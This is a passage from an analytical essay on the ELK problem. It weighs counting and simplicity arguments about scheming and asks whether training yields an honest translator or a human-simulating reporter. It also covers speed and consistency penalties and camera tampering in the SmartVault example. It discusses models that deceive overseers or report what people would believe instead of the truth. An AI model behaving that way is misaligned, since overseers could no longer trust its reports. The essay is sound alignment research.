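Judging plausibility too generously would also make the method less useful when every algorithm seems to fail. In *My research methodology*, Christiano says that if all his algorithms look doomed, he tries to combine the failure stories into an account of why alignment might be impossible. He counts this as a second kind of victory because it might reveal the fundamental difficulties. But if the stories relied on biases that no real training procedure has, the account would describe a difficulty with those biases. Wolpert's theorem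 is already an impossibility result of that sort, and we learn nothing about alignment in particular from it.

The footnote about bananas could itself be too strict, because it excludes a very large number of reporters "like" the one that fails in 2022. The exception could begin in any year or depend on any other feature of the input, and the wrong answer could be any string of words. Even if each of these reporters is a billion times less probable than the direct translator, all of them together might not be negligible.

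### Is the number of bad models evidence?

A breaker might argue that training will probably produce a reporter that goes wrong somewhere, because far more reporters do so than answer every question honestly. Researchers have debated arguments of this form mainly in connection with scheming, in which an AI behaves well during training so that it can pursue other goals later. In one version, from Joe Carlsmith's report *Scheming AIs*, a non-schemer needs fairly specific goals to earn high reward, while a schemer can have almost any goal, because behaving well for now serves nearly all of them. In that sense, more of the models that training could produce are schemers.

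Belrose and Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, reply that the same reasoning would show that neural networks never generalise. Their example is a network that learns to add two numbers of up to four digits each. There are 100 million such problems and 19,999 possible sums. Caballero and colleagues trained networks on 992 of the problems. The number of functions from problems to sums that get all 992 right has about 430 million digits, and the share of these functions that get even half of the other problems right was too small for Belrose and Pope's software to compute. If training picked one of these functions at random, the network would almost certainly fail on new problems, but the trained networks generalised.

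Neural networks can represent functions that fit the training data and fail elsewhere, but ordinary training doesn't tend to produce them. Belrose and Pope cite an experiment by Tom Goldstein and colleagues, who added a term to the loss that rewarded a network for doing badly on held-out data. The resulting networks were almost perfect on the training data but scored below 53% on the test data, where guessing would score 50%. Networks trained the ordinary way scored 98.5%, and their parameters were often quite close to those of the bad networks. A breaker who has shown only that a bad reporter exists has therefore not shown much about whether training would produce it.

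Belrose and Pope trace the mistake to the principle of indifference, the rule that we should give every outcome the same probability when we have no reason to favour any. It works for dice, they say, because manufacturers design dice to land on each face equally often. In other cases, the probabilities depend on how we divide up the possibilities. If we divide them into "it happens" and "it doesn't", we can give any event a probability of 50%.

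A more recent essay, *Counting Arguments in AI Safety* (May 2026), illustrates the difficulty with Bertrand's paradox, which concerns the probability that a random chord of a circle (a straight line joining two points on it) is longer than a side of an equilateral triangle whose corners lie on the circle. If we choose the chord's two ends at random, the probability is 1/3. If we choose a random radius, then a random point on it, and draw the chord through that point at right angles to the radius, the probability is 1/2. If we choose the chord's midpoint at random inside the circle, it is 1/4. Each method spreads probability evenly over something different, so the question has no answer until we know how the chord is drawn.

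Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher, objected in the comments under Belrose and Pope's essay that they were wrong to count functions, because one function can be implemented in many ways, and simple functions can be implemented in more ways than complicated ones. For example, a programmer can add any number of irrelevant code comments to a program that fits a straight line to some points, and each version is a different program that draws the same line.

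For example, suppose every program is a string of 20 bits, and the machine ignores whatever comes after the end of the instructions. A rule that needs 8 bits leaves 12 free, so 2^12 = 4,096 strings implement it. A lookup table that needs 14 bits leaves only 6 free, so 2^6 = 64 strings implement it. A randomly chosen string is therefore 64 times as likely to implement the rule as that particular table. Steve Byrnes made the same point in a later comment, calling the counting argument and the simplicity argument two sides of the same coin. If we count strings in this way, networks can still generalise even when bad functions far outnumber good ones.

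The number of alternatives also matters. If 64 lookup tables all fit the data, together they are as likely as the rule. Likewise, a billion banana reporters, each a billion times less probable than the direct translator, would match it in total. Whether this should worry the builder depends on how training selects a reporter. If training behaves like a random draw, the total matters. If it finds the single reporter with the lowest penalty, the direct translator beats every banana reporter, however many there are. Even with a random draw, most of the banana reporters' exceptions would involve different inputs, so the chance of a wrong answer to any particular question could remain tiny, though that is less reassuring to someone who needs every answer to be right.

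Another commenter asked what counting still added once simplicity supplied the weights. The commenter gave the example of a biased coin that lands heads 600 times in 1,000 tosses. Almost every possible guess about its bias is wrong, but we can still be confident that the bias is close to 0.6, because some guesses are much more probable than others. Someone replied in the same thread that one can still count if one weights each item by its probability. Anyone who counts this way then has to defend the weights.

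A breaker who appeals to a majority of possible biases still has to choose how to weight them. Under *Counting Arguments in AI Safety*, a commenter argued that friendly goals would take up a tiny share of almost any space of goals one might choose. The essay's author replied that this was a counting argument about counting arguments, open to the same objections. The author suggested that only a vanishing fraction of the sets of DNA that would produce an animal at least as intelligent as a mouse would give it legs, yet it is not that hard to create a selection process that favours legs. Unlike Belrose and Pope, the author still thinks that counting provides some evidence, but less of it the further the count is from how systems are really trained.

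Hubinger and his critics agreed on more than the tone of their exchange suggests. He accepted that counting functions is never sound, and said that any acceptable way of counting must at least predict that networks generalise. He would have been happy to count the parameter settings of a real network, but did not think anyone understood them well enough. Instead, he reasons with substitutes, such as priors over programs or circuits of varying size. One of his critics replied that these do not apply to deep learning, which adjusts the parameters of a network whose structure, size and running time are fixed. They still disagreed about whether conclusions drawn from such substitutes apply to real networks.

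Hubinger's minimum requirement rules out a bias that would make networks fail at addition, but it does not distinguish between the two reporters in the SmartVault. If the builder holds back some of the easy questions as a test, the human simulator and the direct translator both answer them all correctly. Both generalise, and they differ only on questions for which nobody has reliable labels. Most of Hubinger's own published analyses of this kind compare these two reporters, because he finds the problem substantially more tractable than deception. With only two candidates, the breaker can ask directly which one a given bias would favour, without counting a vast population of models.

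## When is simulating the human simpler than translating honestly?

When two reporters fit the labels equally well, the tie-breaker determines which one training produces. Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) prove a version of this in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*. Suppose the person or system that grades an AI's answers makes no mistakes during training but would make some elsewhere. Then a training strategy that is indifferent between all the AIs that do as well as possible in training may produce one that reports the grader's best guess. The theorem assumes this indifference, so it does not apply to a builder who penalises one kind of reporter. It also assumes that the AI and the people describe the world with the same variables, which leaves nothing to translate. The simplest tie-breaker in the ELK report is a penalty on complexity, and the objection to it is that translation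 may be hard.

### The two lengths

The builder hopes that the direct translator is the shorter program. It only has to specify where each human concept appears in the predictor, like a dictionary. The human simulator has to contain a person's whole model of the world, including how the concepts depend on one another, because it needs that model to run inference. The builder can widen the gap by training a reporter to answer a single question, such as where the diamond is. The translator then needs only a few dictionary entries, but the simulator still needs most of the human model, because a person might use almost anything they know to interpret a video. Christiano and colleagues add that one trustworthy narrow reporter would be useful, because a builder could train a general reporter to agree with it.

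The breaker answers that the simulator's length depends only on the person, while the translator's also depends on the predictor and has no obvious upper limit. Suppose we ask how many people are in the room, and the predictor represents the room in terms of low-level physics. The translator needs a dictionary that connects those terms to "people". The dictionary could get longer with each step as the predictor's representation moves from solid objects to molecules, then to atoms, then to fields.

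Leaving out the code that both reporters use to put beliefs into words, we can write

length(H) = m + r

length(T) = k × e × d

Here m is the length of the human model, and r is the code that reads the video and actions from the predictor and runs inference. The dictionary covers k concepts, and each entry takes e bits for every layer of abstraction between the person and the predictor. There are d layers. The lengths are equal when

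d = (m + r) / (k × e)

As an invented example, suppose the human model takes 10 million bits, r takes 1 million, and honest translation takes 200 bits per concept per layer. With 10,000 concepts, simulating the human becomes simpler than translating honestly once the model has more than 5.5 layers. For a narrow question that involves only 10 concepts, that happens only above 5,500 layers.

| Layers | Translator, all concepts (bits) | Translator, 10 concepts (bits) | Human simulator (bits) |
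|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 million | 2,000 | 11 million |
| 5 | 10 million | 10,000 | 11 million |
| 6 | 12 million | 12,000 | 11 million |
| 6,000 | 12 billion | 12 million | 11 million |

At 5 layers, the general translator is a million bits shorter than the simulator, so a simplicity prior makes it 2^1,000,000 times as probable. The odds abruptly reverse at 6 layers.

For this to work, the dictionary only has to pass 11 million bits eventually; it need not grow linearly. Christiano and colleagues concede that their physics example could not continue forever, because the physical world has finite complexity. They expect even narrow translators to lose in the end. But with these numbers, the narrow question needs a thousand times as many layers as the general one, and nobody has described a predictor that far from human thinking. Asking one question at a time therefore makes the breaker's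 test case much harder to specify, though it does not rule it out.

### Could the dictionary be short after all?

Christiano's note *Answering questions honestly given world model mismatches* gives the honest answer a formula to set beside the one for HumanAnswer:

IntendedAnswer(q, ω) = Answer(q, c(P′(s′ | O′(s′) = ω)))

The primed symbols are the AI's counterparts of the human's states, beliefs and observations. The AI works out what is probably happening in its own terms, and c maps that into human terms. HumanAnswer does not include c, so Christiano worried that it would be simpler than translating honestly.

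Christiano was not very confident in the argument, which he called "kind of shaky". The AI's model and the map c together nearly determine the human model, so writing down c already supplies much of the information the simulator needs. The two models also describe the same world, so writing down the human model may take few extra bits given the AI's model. The relevant comparison is then between the length of c and the number of these extra bits. He still thought that the simulator could easily be simpler. People may have arrived at their model by looking for simple theories that predict well, in which case a simplicity prior is close to the best way to encode it. He saw no reason why choosing a map at random should encode it as well.

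A dictionary can also define a word without spelling out what it refers to. Christiano and colleagues imagine a predictor that reasons about quarks. The reporter might specify a diamond as some configuration of quarks that is rare, occurs in the Earth's mantle, and is hard and sparkly. A few such facts might pick out the right configuration, and everything else people know about diamonds would confirm it. The entry would then consist of these facts and a search procedure, and its length would depend much less on the number of layers.

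The human simulator also passes these tests, because anything a person would take for a diamond will seem hard and sparkly to that person. So the search needs another condition that excludes the simulator, and Christiano and colleagues do not know whether a simple one exists.

A builder could instead try to make the simulator longer by having AI assistants collect observations in increasingly ingenious ways. In his note, Christiano doubts that this would work, because the simulator might treat the assistants as being as clever as itself, without storing the details of what they do.

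### Large objects in the Game of Life

The ELK report's Game of Life example is detailed enough to check. The physics of its world are the Game of Life's rules, which apply to a grid of cells that are each alive or dead. A live cell with two or three live neighbours stays alive, a dead cell with exactly three becomes alive, and every other cell is dead at the next step.

The predictor encodes the rules and assigns a probability to each possible history of the grid. It discards the histories that conflict with the sensor readings so far, rescales the remaining probabilities to add up to 1, and uses them to forecast the next observations.

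People in this world can see only how many cells are alive in each 1,000-by-1,000 block. They have inferred a few kinds of object from these counts. Type D has size 5 and moves diagonally. Type E has size 13 and moves horizontally or vertically, twice as fast. They call a region "Active" if it changes unpredictably, and they know that an Active region emits a D on 2% of steps and an E on 0.1%.

Now someone asks how likely a certain place is to contain a D at a certain time. The translator looks up the pattern of cells that forms a D and adds up the probabilities of all the histories in which that pattern appears there at that time. The simulator takes each history, computes the counts a person would see, runs the person's inference on them, and reports how probable the person would find a D.

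*Answering Questions Honestly in the Game of Life*, an earlier version of the example, describes a case where the simulator and the translator disagree. People protect something with thick walls of cells that never change. An adversary turns part of a wall into a churning region that keeps its cell count so steady that it looks still. A person who sees the usual count would conclude that the wall is intact, so the simulator reports that it is, while the translator checks the cells and reports that it isn't.

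Christiano and colleagues assume that most of the code in both reporters is short. What remains is the translator's table of cell patterns and the simulator's copy of what people believe about objects. Suppose the objects get bigger. A five-cell D fits in a 3-by-3 box, so the table can store it in 9 bits. An object in a 1,000-by-1,000 box takes a million bits if the table lists every cell. Meanwhile, a person's description might change from "size 5" to "size 400,000", and writing the larger number takes only 19 bits instead of 3. For k objects that each fill a box of n cells, the lengths are roughly

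length(T) ≈ k × n

length(H) ≈ m + k × log₂ n

With five kinds of object and an invented human model of 20,000 bits, simulating the human becomes simpler than translating honestly at just over 4,000 cells per object. The report gives no formula for the size of the human model, only the assumption that it grows more slowly than the number of cells.

The appendix makes a parallel argument about running time. To find an object in a history, the translator has to compare every cell of the pattern, so its work grows in proportion to n. The simulator has to check whether the counts fit a history of objects. Christiano and colleagues assume that people's observations become coarser as objects become larger, so the number of counts grows more slowly than the number of cells. If the blocks stayed the same size, the simulator's work would also grow in proportion to n for very large objects, although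 there would still be far fewer counts than cells.

### Do familiar objects have long descriptions?

The argument about length assumes that the table has to list every cell. But any program that produces a pattern can serve as its description, and short programs can produce some very large patterns. A solid square of a million live cells takes one line of code. If a million-cell pattern grows from a 10-by-10 seed in 5,000 steps, we can describe it with 100 bits for the seed, 13 for the number of steps, and a program that applies the rules. The table grows in proportion to the number of cells only if the patterns can't be compressed.

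Most patterns cannot be shortened much. There are 2^n patterns of n cells but fewer than 2^(n−20) programs shorter than n − 20 bits, so fewer than one pattern in a million can be shortened by more than 20 bits. But this proportion need not hold for the patterns people name, because people name things they keep running into.

In the example, an Active region emits an E on 0.1% of steps. If a region emits at most one object per step, no more than 1,000 kinds of object can be that common. The translator could simulate random regions for long enough, rank the objects by how often they appear, and store E's place in the ranking, which takes at most 10 bits. The length of the program that simulates and ranks doesn't depend on how many cells an E contains. The program would be extremely slow, but a penalty on length doesn't take running time into account.

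Conversely, an object that takes a million bits to describe would come out of random debris with probability around 2^(−1,000,000), so nobody would have a word for it. The breaker needs objects that are large, incompressible and familiar, which random debris will not produce.

The breaker could say that the world started with such objects in it. A predictor that forecasts well would then have to represent them, so its parameters would already store their patterns. Whether the translator must store them again depends on what it can read. In the ELK report's basic setup, the reporter reads the predictor's current state, which represents the objects that are probably present now but does not label them.

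An everyday concept such as "chair" also covers an astronomical number of arrangements of atoms, whereas an E in the example is a single pattern. The translator needs a rule for recognising chairs, and the Game of Life example doesn't show how fast such a rule grows as the description of the world gets finer. The example does show that the simulator can be shorter in a world people can specify exactly, provided that the objects are incompressible. It is much weaker evidence that the simulator is shorter whenever the predictor is detailed enough.

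### Making the dictionary pay for itself

If the translator is long because it depends on many details of the predictor, then it also contains a lot of information about the predictor. The builder tries to turn this to advantage with the penalty on reporters that work with many different predictors:

score(R) = length(R) + log₂ N(R)

N(R) is the number of predictors with which the reporter's answers look plausible to a person. Suppose the translator checks for a diamond by testing whether the predictor's 38th and 187th nodes are equal. With a predictor in which those nodes represent something else, its answers would be gibberish.

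Nobody can count all possible predictors, so the proposed algorithm estimates how hard it is to find another one. It starts from the real predictor and uses gradient descent to look for a simpler one that still gives plausible answers through the same reporter. The penalty increases as the replacement gets simpler.

Go back to the invented numbers and suppose there are 8 layers, so that the translator takes 16 million bits and the simulator 11 million. Suppose also that there are 2^100,000,000 possible predictors, and that the simulator works with nearly all of them but the dictionary with only one in 2^10,000,000. In millions of bits, the scores are:

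| Reporter | Length | log₂ of the number of predictors | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct translator | 16 | 90 | 106 |
| Human simulator | 11 | 100 | 111 |
| Spot-checking simulator, predictor takes 100 million bits to describe | 111 | 0 | 111 |
| Spot-checking simulator, predictor takes 1 million bits to describe | 12 | 0 | 12 |

The penalty reverses the order of the first two reporters. The breaker then proposes a spot-checking reporter, which carries a description of the intended predictor. Before each answer, it compares one randomly chosen part of the predictor with that description, and gives a nonsense answer if they differ. A single check will often miss a small change, but checks over many questions will catch some, and the resulting nonsense answers are enough to make the reporter inconsistent with every predictor except the intended one. This reporter easily scores best if the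 predictor is short, but if the predictor is long, the added length of the description cancels out the benefit of avoiding the penalty.

A short predictor also undermines the reasoning behind the penalty. Christiano and colleagues justify the penalty by saying that the reporter's parameters could also help define the predictor, so the predictor and translator together might be shorter than the predictor and simulator together. But the dictionary cannot save more bits than the predictor contains. If the predictor takes 1 million bits, the dictionary can save at most 1 million, which is too little to offset the translator being 5 million bits longer than the simulator.

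A huge predictor can have a short description if it reuses the same parameters many times. For example, every atom obeys the same laws, and the same three rules govern a Game of Life grid of any size. But a good predictor also needs probabilities for how the world starts out, including the arrangements of atoms that make up people, and Christiano and colleagues acknowledge that this part has to be complicated. They doubt that this makes the penalty work, but say that the question isn't completely settled.

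I think the question is less settled than their doubt suggests, because the breaker's two requirements are in tension. The predictor has to be short, since otherwise the dictionary would save as much length as it adds, and the familiar patterns need long descriptions, since otherwise the translator would be short too. A world with simple laws and a simple beginning tends to produce familiar patterns with short descriptions, while a complicated beginning makes the predictor longer.

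Christiano and colleagues reply that where the extra length concerns people, it helps the simulator and the translator equally, because the simulator's knowledge of people compresses that part of the predictor just as well as the translator does. This reply does not cover the shapes of familiar objects, where the dictionary might still save at least as much length as it adds.

### Reusing the predictor's model of people

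A predictor that forecasts videos with people in them must already model people, and a reporter might reuse that model instead of building its own. In the invented example, the simulator would then need only the 1 million bits for reading the video and running inference, making it simpler than the general translator from the first layer. *Answering Questions Honestly in the Game of Life* similarly argues that a system that answers people's questions already needs both its own model of the world and theirs, so simulating a person adds very little.

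Christiano considered this case in an earlier post, *A problem and three ideas*. He supposed that the predictor's world model takes a trillion bits, answering honestly adds 10,000, and predicting human answers adds 1,000. Predicting human answers takes fewer bits than answering honestly because the world model already models people who know what words mean.

Christiano also sketched a way to remove the 9,000-bit advantage. The training procedure first chooses half of the world model and both answering parts, which takes half a trillion bits plus 11,000. It then chooses the other half, which includes the details of how people behave, but accepts only versions in which the two parts agree on the training questions. If only one version in 2^10,000 has people who use language correctly, this condition saves 10,000 bits. The total is then a trillion plus 1,000, the same as for the model that only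 predicts human answers. This procedure needs more computation, because finding a version that agrees is a hard search. It also only produces a tie, so Christiano needed a further step to favor the honest part.

The ELK report discusses the case where the reporter reuses the predictor's model of people in an appendix on weight sharing, although it says that such reuse seems almost inevitable if the two train together. Christiano and colleagues reason that even if a builder prevents reuse, the reporter could still learn its own model of people, which may be simpler than translating. A method that handles that problem will probably have to rely on something other than simplicity, so it should handle reuse too. The case without reuse also needs fewer assumptions, because it doesn't require the predictor to model people.

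That is a good reason for a theorist to study the case without reuse. Reuse matters more for someone estimating which reporter an actual system would learn, because it could favour the simulator long before the dictionary becomes enormous. However, the reporter has to find the model of people inside the predictor, which may itself require some translation if the predictor represents people in an alien way.

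### From the shortest reporter to the trained one

We can infer which reporter training will select from their lengths only if training returns the reporter with the lowest score. Christiano and colleagues assume this when the losses tie. But gradient descent moves in small steps and does not compare every reporter. Suppose the simulator scores 4 and the translator 5, but every gradual path from one to the other passes through reporters that answer badly and score 9. If training reaches the translator first, it may stay there. For the same reason, the builder may make the translator the shortest reporter and still end up with a different one. Which reporters training tends to produce is an empirical question.

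The pseudocode also replaces description length with the sum of the squared weights. A commenter under *A problem and three ideas* explains that this penalty amounts to a Gaussian prior, a bell curve for each weight:

−log P(θ) = (θ₁² + θ₂² + …) / 2σ² + constant

where σ is the width of the curve. The penalty therefore does measure a kind of description length, but one that encodes each weight separately and makes small weights cheap. A million weights that all equal 0.5 cost 250,000, exactly as much as a million weights that switch between 0.5 and −0.5 with no pattern, although a program could write out the first list in one line. The penalty can also change when the function does not. Multiplying an input by 10 and then by 0.1 has the same effect as multiplying it by 1 twice, but the squares add up to 100.01 in one case and 2 in the other.

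This matters most for the spot-checking reporter, which is favored because a repetitive predictor has a short description. Under a penalty on squared weights, repetition helps only if the network's architecture lets it reuse the same weights. Christiano and colleagues say in a footnote that squared weights are probably not the most realistic choice and that a builder would have to be careful about the architecture.

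Some evidence suggests that the two measures can give different results. In *A Minimum Description Length Approach to Regularization in Neural Networks* (2025), networks trained with a penalty on squared weights had much longer encodings than networks trained to keep the encoding itself short. Counting parameters is no more reliable, since *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (2026) describes the relationship between parameter count and effective complexity as unclear during fine-tuning, which is how the builder trains the reporter.

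### Shortest in which language?

Even an exact description length depends on the language of the description, as Goodman's "grue" showed for ordinary words. For programming languages there is a limit to how much. Let K_A(x) be the length of the shortest program that produces x in language A, and K_B(x) the same for language B. If both languages can express any computation, the invariance theorem says that there is a constant C such that, for every x,

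|K_A(x) − K_B(x)| ≤ C

The proof uses an interpreter for B written in A. Putting this interpreter in front of any program written in B gives a program in A that is longer by the interpreter's length, whatever x is. The same works in the other direction, and C is the length of the longer interpreter.

The breaker's general argument still holds if the language changes. If the dictionary grows without limit and the simulator does not, the translator eventually becomes longer than the simulator in every language, though the point where this happens differs between languages. In the first invented example, the lengths crossed at 5.5 layers. If C is 1 million bits, changing the language could lengthen either one by a million bits and shorten the other by as much, so the crossing could come anywhere from 4.5 to 6.5 layers.

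The theorem is less helpful for a single system. Christiano's two answering parts differ by 9,000 bits, so the theorem allows their order to reverse if its constant exceeds 4,500 bits, or about 560 characters of text. A programming language with a built-in command for "what would a person say?" favours the simulator, and one with built-in commands for common objects might favour the translator. The theorem also doesn't cover a neural network of fixed size, because such a network cannot express every computation. The network's architecture could make one of the answering parts much harder to express than it would be in any ordinary programming language.

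This does not help a builder who promises a method for every predictor. The builder has to choose the architecture first, and the breaker can then stipulate a predictor with as many layers as necessary, up to the limit set by the complexity of the world. But someone who has already trained a predictor cannot tell from the argument which side of the crossing that predictor is on.

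## When is simulating the human faster, or a smaller circuit?

A builder who cannot tell which reporter is shorter can penalise computation instead. The human simulator has to run inference to answer even one question, while the direct translator only has to look something up. Christiano and colleagues suggest adding the reporter's running time to the loss, or capping its computation. They would again consider training a reporter on one question at a time, since the translator should answer a single question quickly.

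The breaker responds, as before, by enlarging the predictor. If the predictor has 10^13 nodes, almost any question might require the translator to look at many of them. If a question involves one node in a thousand and each takes one operation, the translator does 10^10 operations. The simulator does its inference in the human net, which stays the same size, so the simulator is faster if that inference takes fewer than 10^10 operations.

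### How hard is the simulator's inference?

The crudest way to run exact inference is to try every combination of values for the unknown variables. With 34 unknown yes-or-no variables, there are 2^34 combinations, or about 17 billion, so the translator already needs less computation. With 1,000, there are about 10^301 combinations, which is more than the number of nodes in any predictor that could exist.

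Many nets allow a much quicker method. If 1,000 yes-or-no variables form a chain, with each depending only on the one before, a program can work along the chain with about four multiplications per link, or about 4,000 in total. Treewidth measures how far a network departs from a simple chain or branching shape. Kwisthout, Bodlaender and van der Gaag (2010) explain in *The Necessity of Bounded Treewidth for Efficient Inference in Bayesian Networks* that exact inference takes time proportional to the size of the network if its treewidth has a fixed limit. For yes-or-no variables and treewidth w, the number of operations is roughly the number of nodes times 2^(w+1). Simulating a human net of 10,000 nodes with treewidth 10 would therefore take about 20 million operations, 500 times fewer than the translator needs.

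Christiano and colleagues find it implausible that people's whole model of the world is this easy to reason with, since someone who sees an encrypted message, for example, would have to infer the original text. They therefore imagine a simulator that does the best inference it can. The translator could then have an advantage, because it can reuse the inference the predictor has already run in its own net to forecast the video, while the simulator has to start from scratch. A larger predictor has done more inference for the translator to reuse, so this advantage may grow as fast as the computation needed to read the predictor.

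The breaker's counterexample is that the training questions may need only easy inference. An encrypted message is hard for the simulator, but the predictor cannot decrypt it either, so the translator has no answer to reuse and both reporters fail. If every other training question is easy, the simulator matches the translator's loss with little computation. To prevent this, the builder needs questions that would take the simulator a lot of computation, but that the predictor has to work out anyway to forecast the video. Someone also has to know the right answers. Such questions may exist, because a person who hides an object knows where it is without inferring anything. Even then, the builder has to check that no other shortcut would save the simulator more time than translating.

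Christiano and colleagues say that this counterexample leaves much more hope than the earlier ones. They cannot rule out that a clever dataset would give the translator a large enough advantage, and they leave the idea for further research.

The result also depends on what the builder counts as time. The report's pseudocode measures the reporter's running time by the clock. On a machine with enough processors, that depends on the longest chain of operations in which each must wait for the one before. For example, a program can combine 10^10 values in pairs, then combine the results in pairs, and so on, finishing in 34 rounds. A huge predictor therefore makes translation use many operations without necessarily making it slow, so the breaker's argument needs a penalty on total operations. Christiano and colleagues note that a builder would in practice calculate the amount of computation from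 the architecture, because gradient descent cannot easily adjust a network to reduce its measured running time.

### Hard inference after the Exponential Time Hypothesis

The 2021 ELK report says that the world contains "exponentially challenging" inference problems. At the time, computer scientists often justified such statements with the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which has since turned out to be false.

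The exponential time hypothesis (ETH) concerns 3-SAT, the problem of setting n variables to true or false so that every clause in a list holds. Each clause states up to three conditions, such as "a is true" or "b is false", and holds if at least one is met. According to ETH, there is some constant ε > 0 for which no algorithm solves every such problem in time 2^(εn).

Anyone can turn a 3-SAT problem into a Bayes net. Each variable becomes a node that is true with probability 1/2, and each clause becomes a node that is true when the clause holds. A chain of further nodes checks whether all the clauses so far are true. Then

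P(last node is true) = (number of solutions) / 2^n

With three variables and the clauses "a or b" and "not a, or c", four of the eight settings satisfy both clauses, so a uniformly random setting satisfies them with probability 1/2. A fast method for exact inference in every Bayes net would therefore solve 3-SAT quickly.

In October 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic refuted ETH with algorithms that AI models had found. Both algorithms count the solutions, and Brunner, Demaine and colleagues (2026), in *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH*, give their running time as

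2^(O(n log log n / √(log n)))

The exponent grows only slightly more slowly than n. If we ignore the constant hidden in the O and use base-2 logarithms, the exponent is about 0.97n for a million variables, 0.66n for 2^100 variables, and 0.13n for 2^10,000.

If P ≠ NP, which remains unproven, no algorithm can run exact inference on every Bayes net in polynomial time. Brunner and colleagues propose relying on the Satisfiability Hypothesis, a 1990 conjecture by Stearns and Hunt that the new algorithms do not contradict. They prove it equivalent to the claim that no algorithm solves 3-SAT in time 2^(n^(1−ε)) for any fixed ε > 0. They also show that, under this hypothesis, if formulas of size s can be efficiently converted into instances of another problem with size about s^b, then no algorithm solves that problem in time 2^(O(L^(1/b−ε))), where L is the instance size. The Bayes net above has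 about n + 2m nodes for m clauses, so b is 1, and exact inference still takes nearly exponential time in the worst case if the hypothesis is true.

Kwisthout and colleagues used ETH to prove that efficient inference in Bayes nets requires small treewidth, if the algorithm has to accept arbitrary networks. The proof no longer establishes this, though it may still be true. This does not affect a breaker who gives the human net a small treewidth, because the fast algorithms for such nets don't depend on ETH.

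The encrypted message is still a good example of hard inference. *Simulating Nondeterministic Turing Machines in Subexponential Deterministic Time* (Strassle, 2026) extends the new algorithms to any problem for which a machine could guess an answer and check it in t steps. An ordinary machine can then solve the problem in time 2^(O(t log log t / √(log t))). But t includes all the work of checking a guess, so if a key has k bits and checking one takes k² steps, this bound is far larger than the time needed to try all 2^k keys.

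The new algorithms would not help a human simulator in practice either. Majdoddin (2026), in *Lowered crossover points of Anthropic's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm*, improved one of them and estimated how large a formula must be before its proven running time beats that of the best older methods. For 3-SAT in general, the formula needs about 2^(8.6 billion) variables, while the observable universe contains roughly 2^266 atoms. For formulas with one clause per variable, it needs about 2^420 clauses. Better algorithms may follow. The complexity theorist Ryan Williams said in The Standard's *Shock, vindication, regret* (2026) that the result opens the possibility of much more efficient computing in many settings. However, Majdoddin also derives a lower bound which suggests that algorithms built on the same plan cannot beat the older methods below about 2^6,000 variables.

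The report's claim should therefore be that the world contains inference problems that no known method can solve in practice, and that no method can solve in polynomial time in every case unless P = NP. This is enough for the builder's argument, which only requires that the simulator's inference take more computation than translation on the training questions.

### Penalising reliance on late stages

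The plain speed penalty doesn't count the computation behind the predictor's results when a reporter reads them. Christiano and colleagues next consider counting it. The predictor works out its forecast in stages, and the video comes last. The human simulator needs the whole video, while the direct translator needs only the facts about the diamond, which the predictor has to work out earlier.

So the builder lets the reporter choose which of the predictor's intermediate results to read, and penalizes it for all the computation that produced them. The builder also has to keep penalizing the reporter's own computation, or the reporter could read only the predictor's inputs and redo all the later stages itself without penalty. In the pseudocode, a single penalty covers both. The reporter receives the random numbers from which the predictor builds its forecast, and has to compute everything else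 it uses.

Suppose a robber tampers with the camera, steals the diamond and puts up a fake screen, which rips much later. The translator can answer "no" as soon as the predictor has predicted that the robber takes the diamond. The simulator has to wait until the end of the video, because its answer depends on whether a person would notice anything.

The breaker describes a reporter that stops even earlier. Working out more of the forecast takes a lot of compute, so a reporter can save a great deal by looking for arguments that already settle the answer. An honest reporter would say that the diamond is in the room once it had found an argument that this is true. The breaker's reporter would also say so if it found an argument that a person will believe the diamond is there.

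Suppose a robber first makes the camera permanently show a safe diamond, and will steal the diamond only if nobody can find out. Once he has tampered with the camera, he may or may not steal the diamond, but people will certainly think it is safe. The breaker's reporter stops at that point and answers "yes".

Training favours this shortcut only if it saves time on the training questions without causing wrong answers. Suppose that in one training case the robber tampers with the camera in minute 3, loses his nerve, and leaves without the diamond in minute 10. The video lasts an hour, and forecasting each minute takes a million operations.

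| Reporter | Forecast it computes (millions) | Its own work (millions) | Total (millions) | Answer in training | Answer if the robber steals the diamond |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct translator | 10 | 2 | 12 | Yes | No |
| Human simulator | 60 | 1 | 61 | Yes | Yes |
| Shortcut reporter | 3 | 3 | 6 | Yes | Yes |

All three reporters give the correct answer in training. The plain speed penalty would have favored the human simulator, because it does the least computation of its own. If the penalty also counts the computation used for the forecast, the translator does better than the human simulator, but the shortcut reporter's penalty is only half the translator's.

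The counterexample requires training cases like this one, in which people's belief is predictable before the truth is, and happens to be right. Christiano and colleagues say only that the reporter can learn the shortcut if it ever helps on the training set. A builder who used only obvious tampering might prevent the reporter from learning the shortcut from such cases. But it could still learn it from others, and nobody can search the data for undetectable tampering. Once a reporter has learned the shortcut, the SmartVault's search for good-looking plans could make things worse by favoring plans that involve early tampering, if that is the only kind that gets the reporter to answer that the diamond is safe.

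### Penalising inconsistent answers

A human simulator handles each input separately, so its answers may be inconsistent across inputs. For example, two predicted futures may be nearly identical, but with tampering that is obvious in only one of them. If a reporter mentions tampering only in that one, it may be tracking what people can see. The builder can compare answers across many inputs and penalise suspicious patterns.

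Christiano and colleagues work out a subtler example. A robber will steal the diamond unless the SmartVault stops him, and the SmartVault's plan includes reading the same memory location over and over. This can corrupt nearby memory, and the predictor assigns a 49% chance that it makes the camera show a safe diamond and a 1% chance that the SmartVault stops the robber. People notice the memory access but don't see why it matters, so they put the chance of tampering at 1% as well.

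The diamond looks safe in about half of the predicted futures. In each of these, the simulator reasons, as a person would, that either someone tampered with the camera or the diamond really is safe. Since the two seemed equally unlikely beforehand, it gives each a probability of about 50%. It almost never reports both, because either one is enough to explain the video.

| Reporter | Tampering | Diamond safe | Both | Both, if independent |
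|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human simulator | 25% | 25% | Under 1% | 6% |
| Direct translator | 49% | 1% | 0.5% | 0.5% |

The translator's answers are consistent with two independent events, but the simulator's are strongly negatively correlated because of the way people explain what they see. The builder can penalise this correlation.

A bad reporter can try to hide the correlation. It starts with the simulator's answers, looks for combinations of properties that would reveal the correlation, and shifts its answers in the opposite direction. To find that direction, it needs information about where people's expectations are wrong. In the example, people expect the diamond to look safe 2% of the time, and the true figure is about 50%. The obvious way to get this information is to run the predictor on many inputs. The compute required grows with the predictor's size, so honest translation might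 take less.

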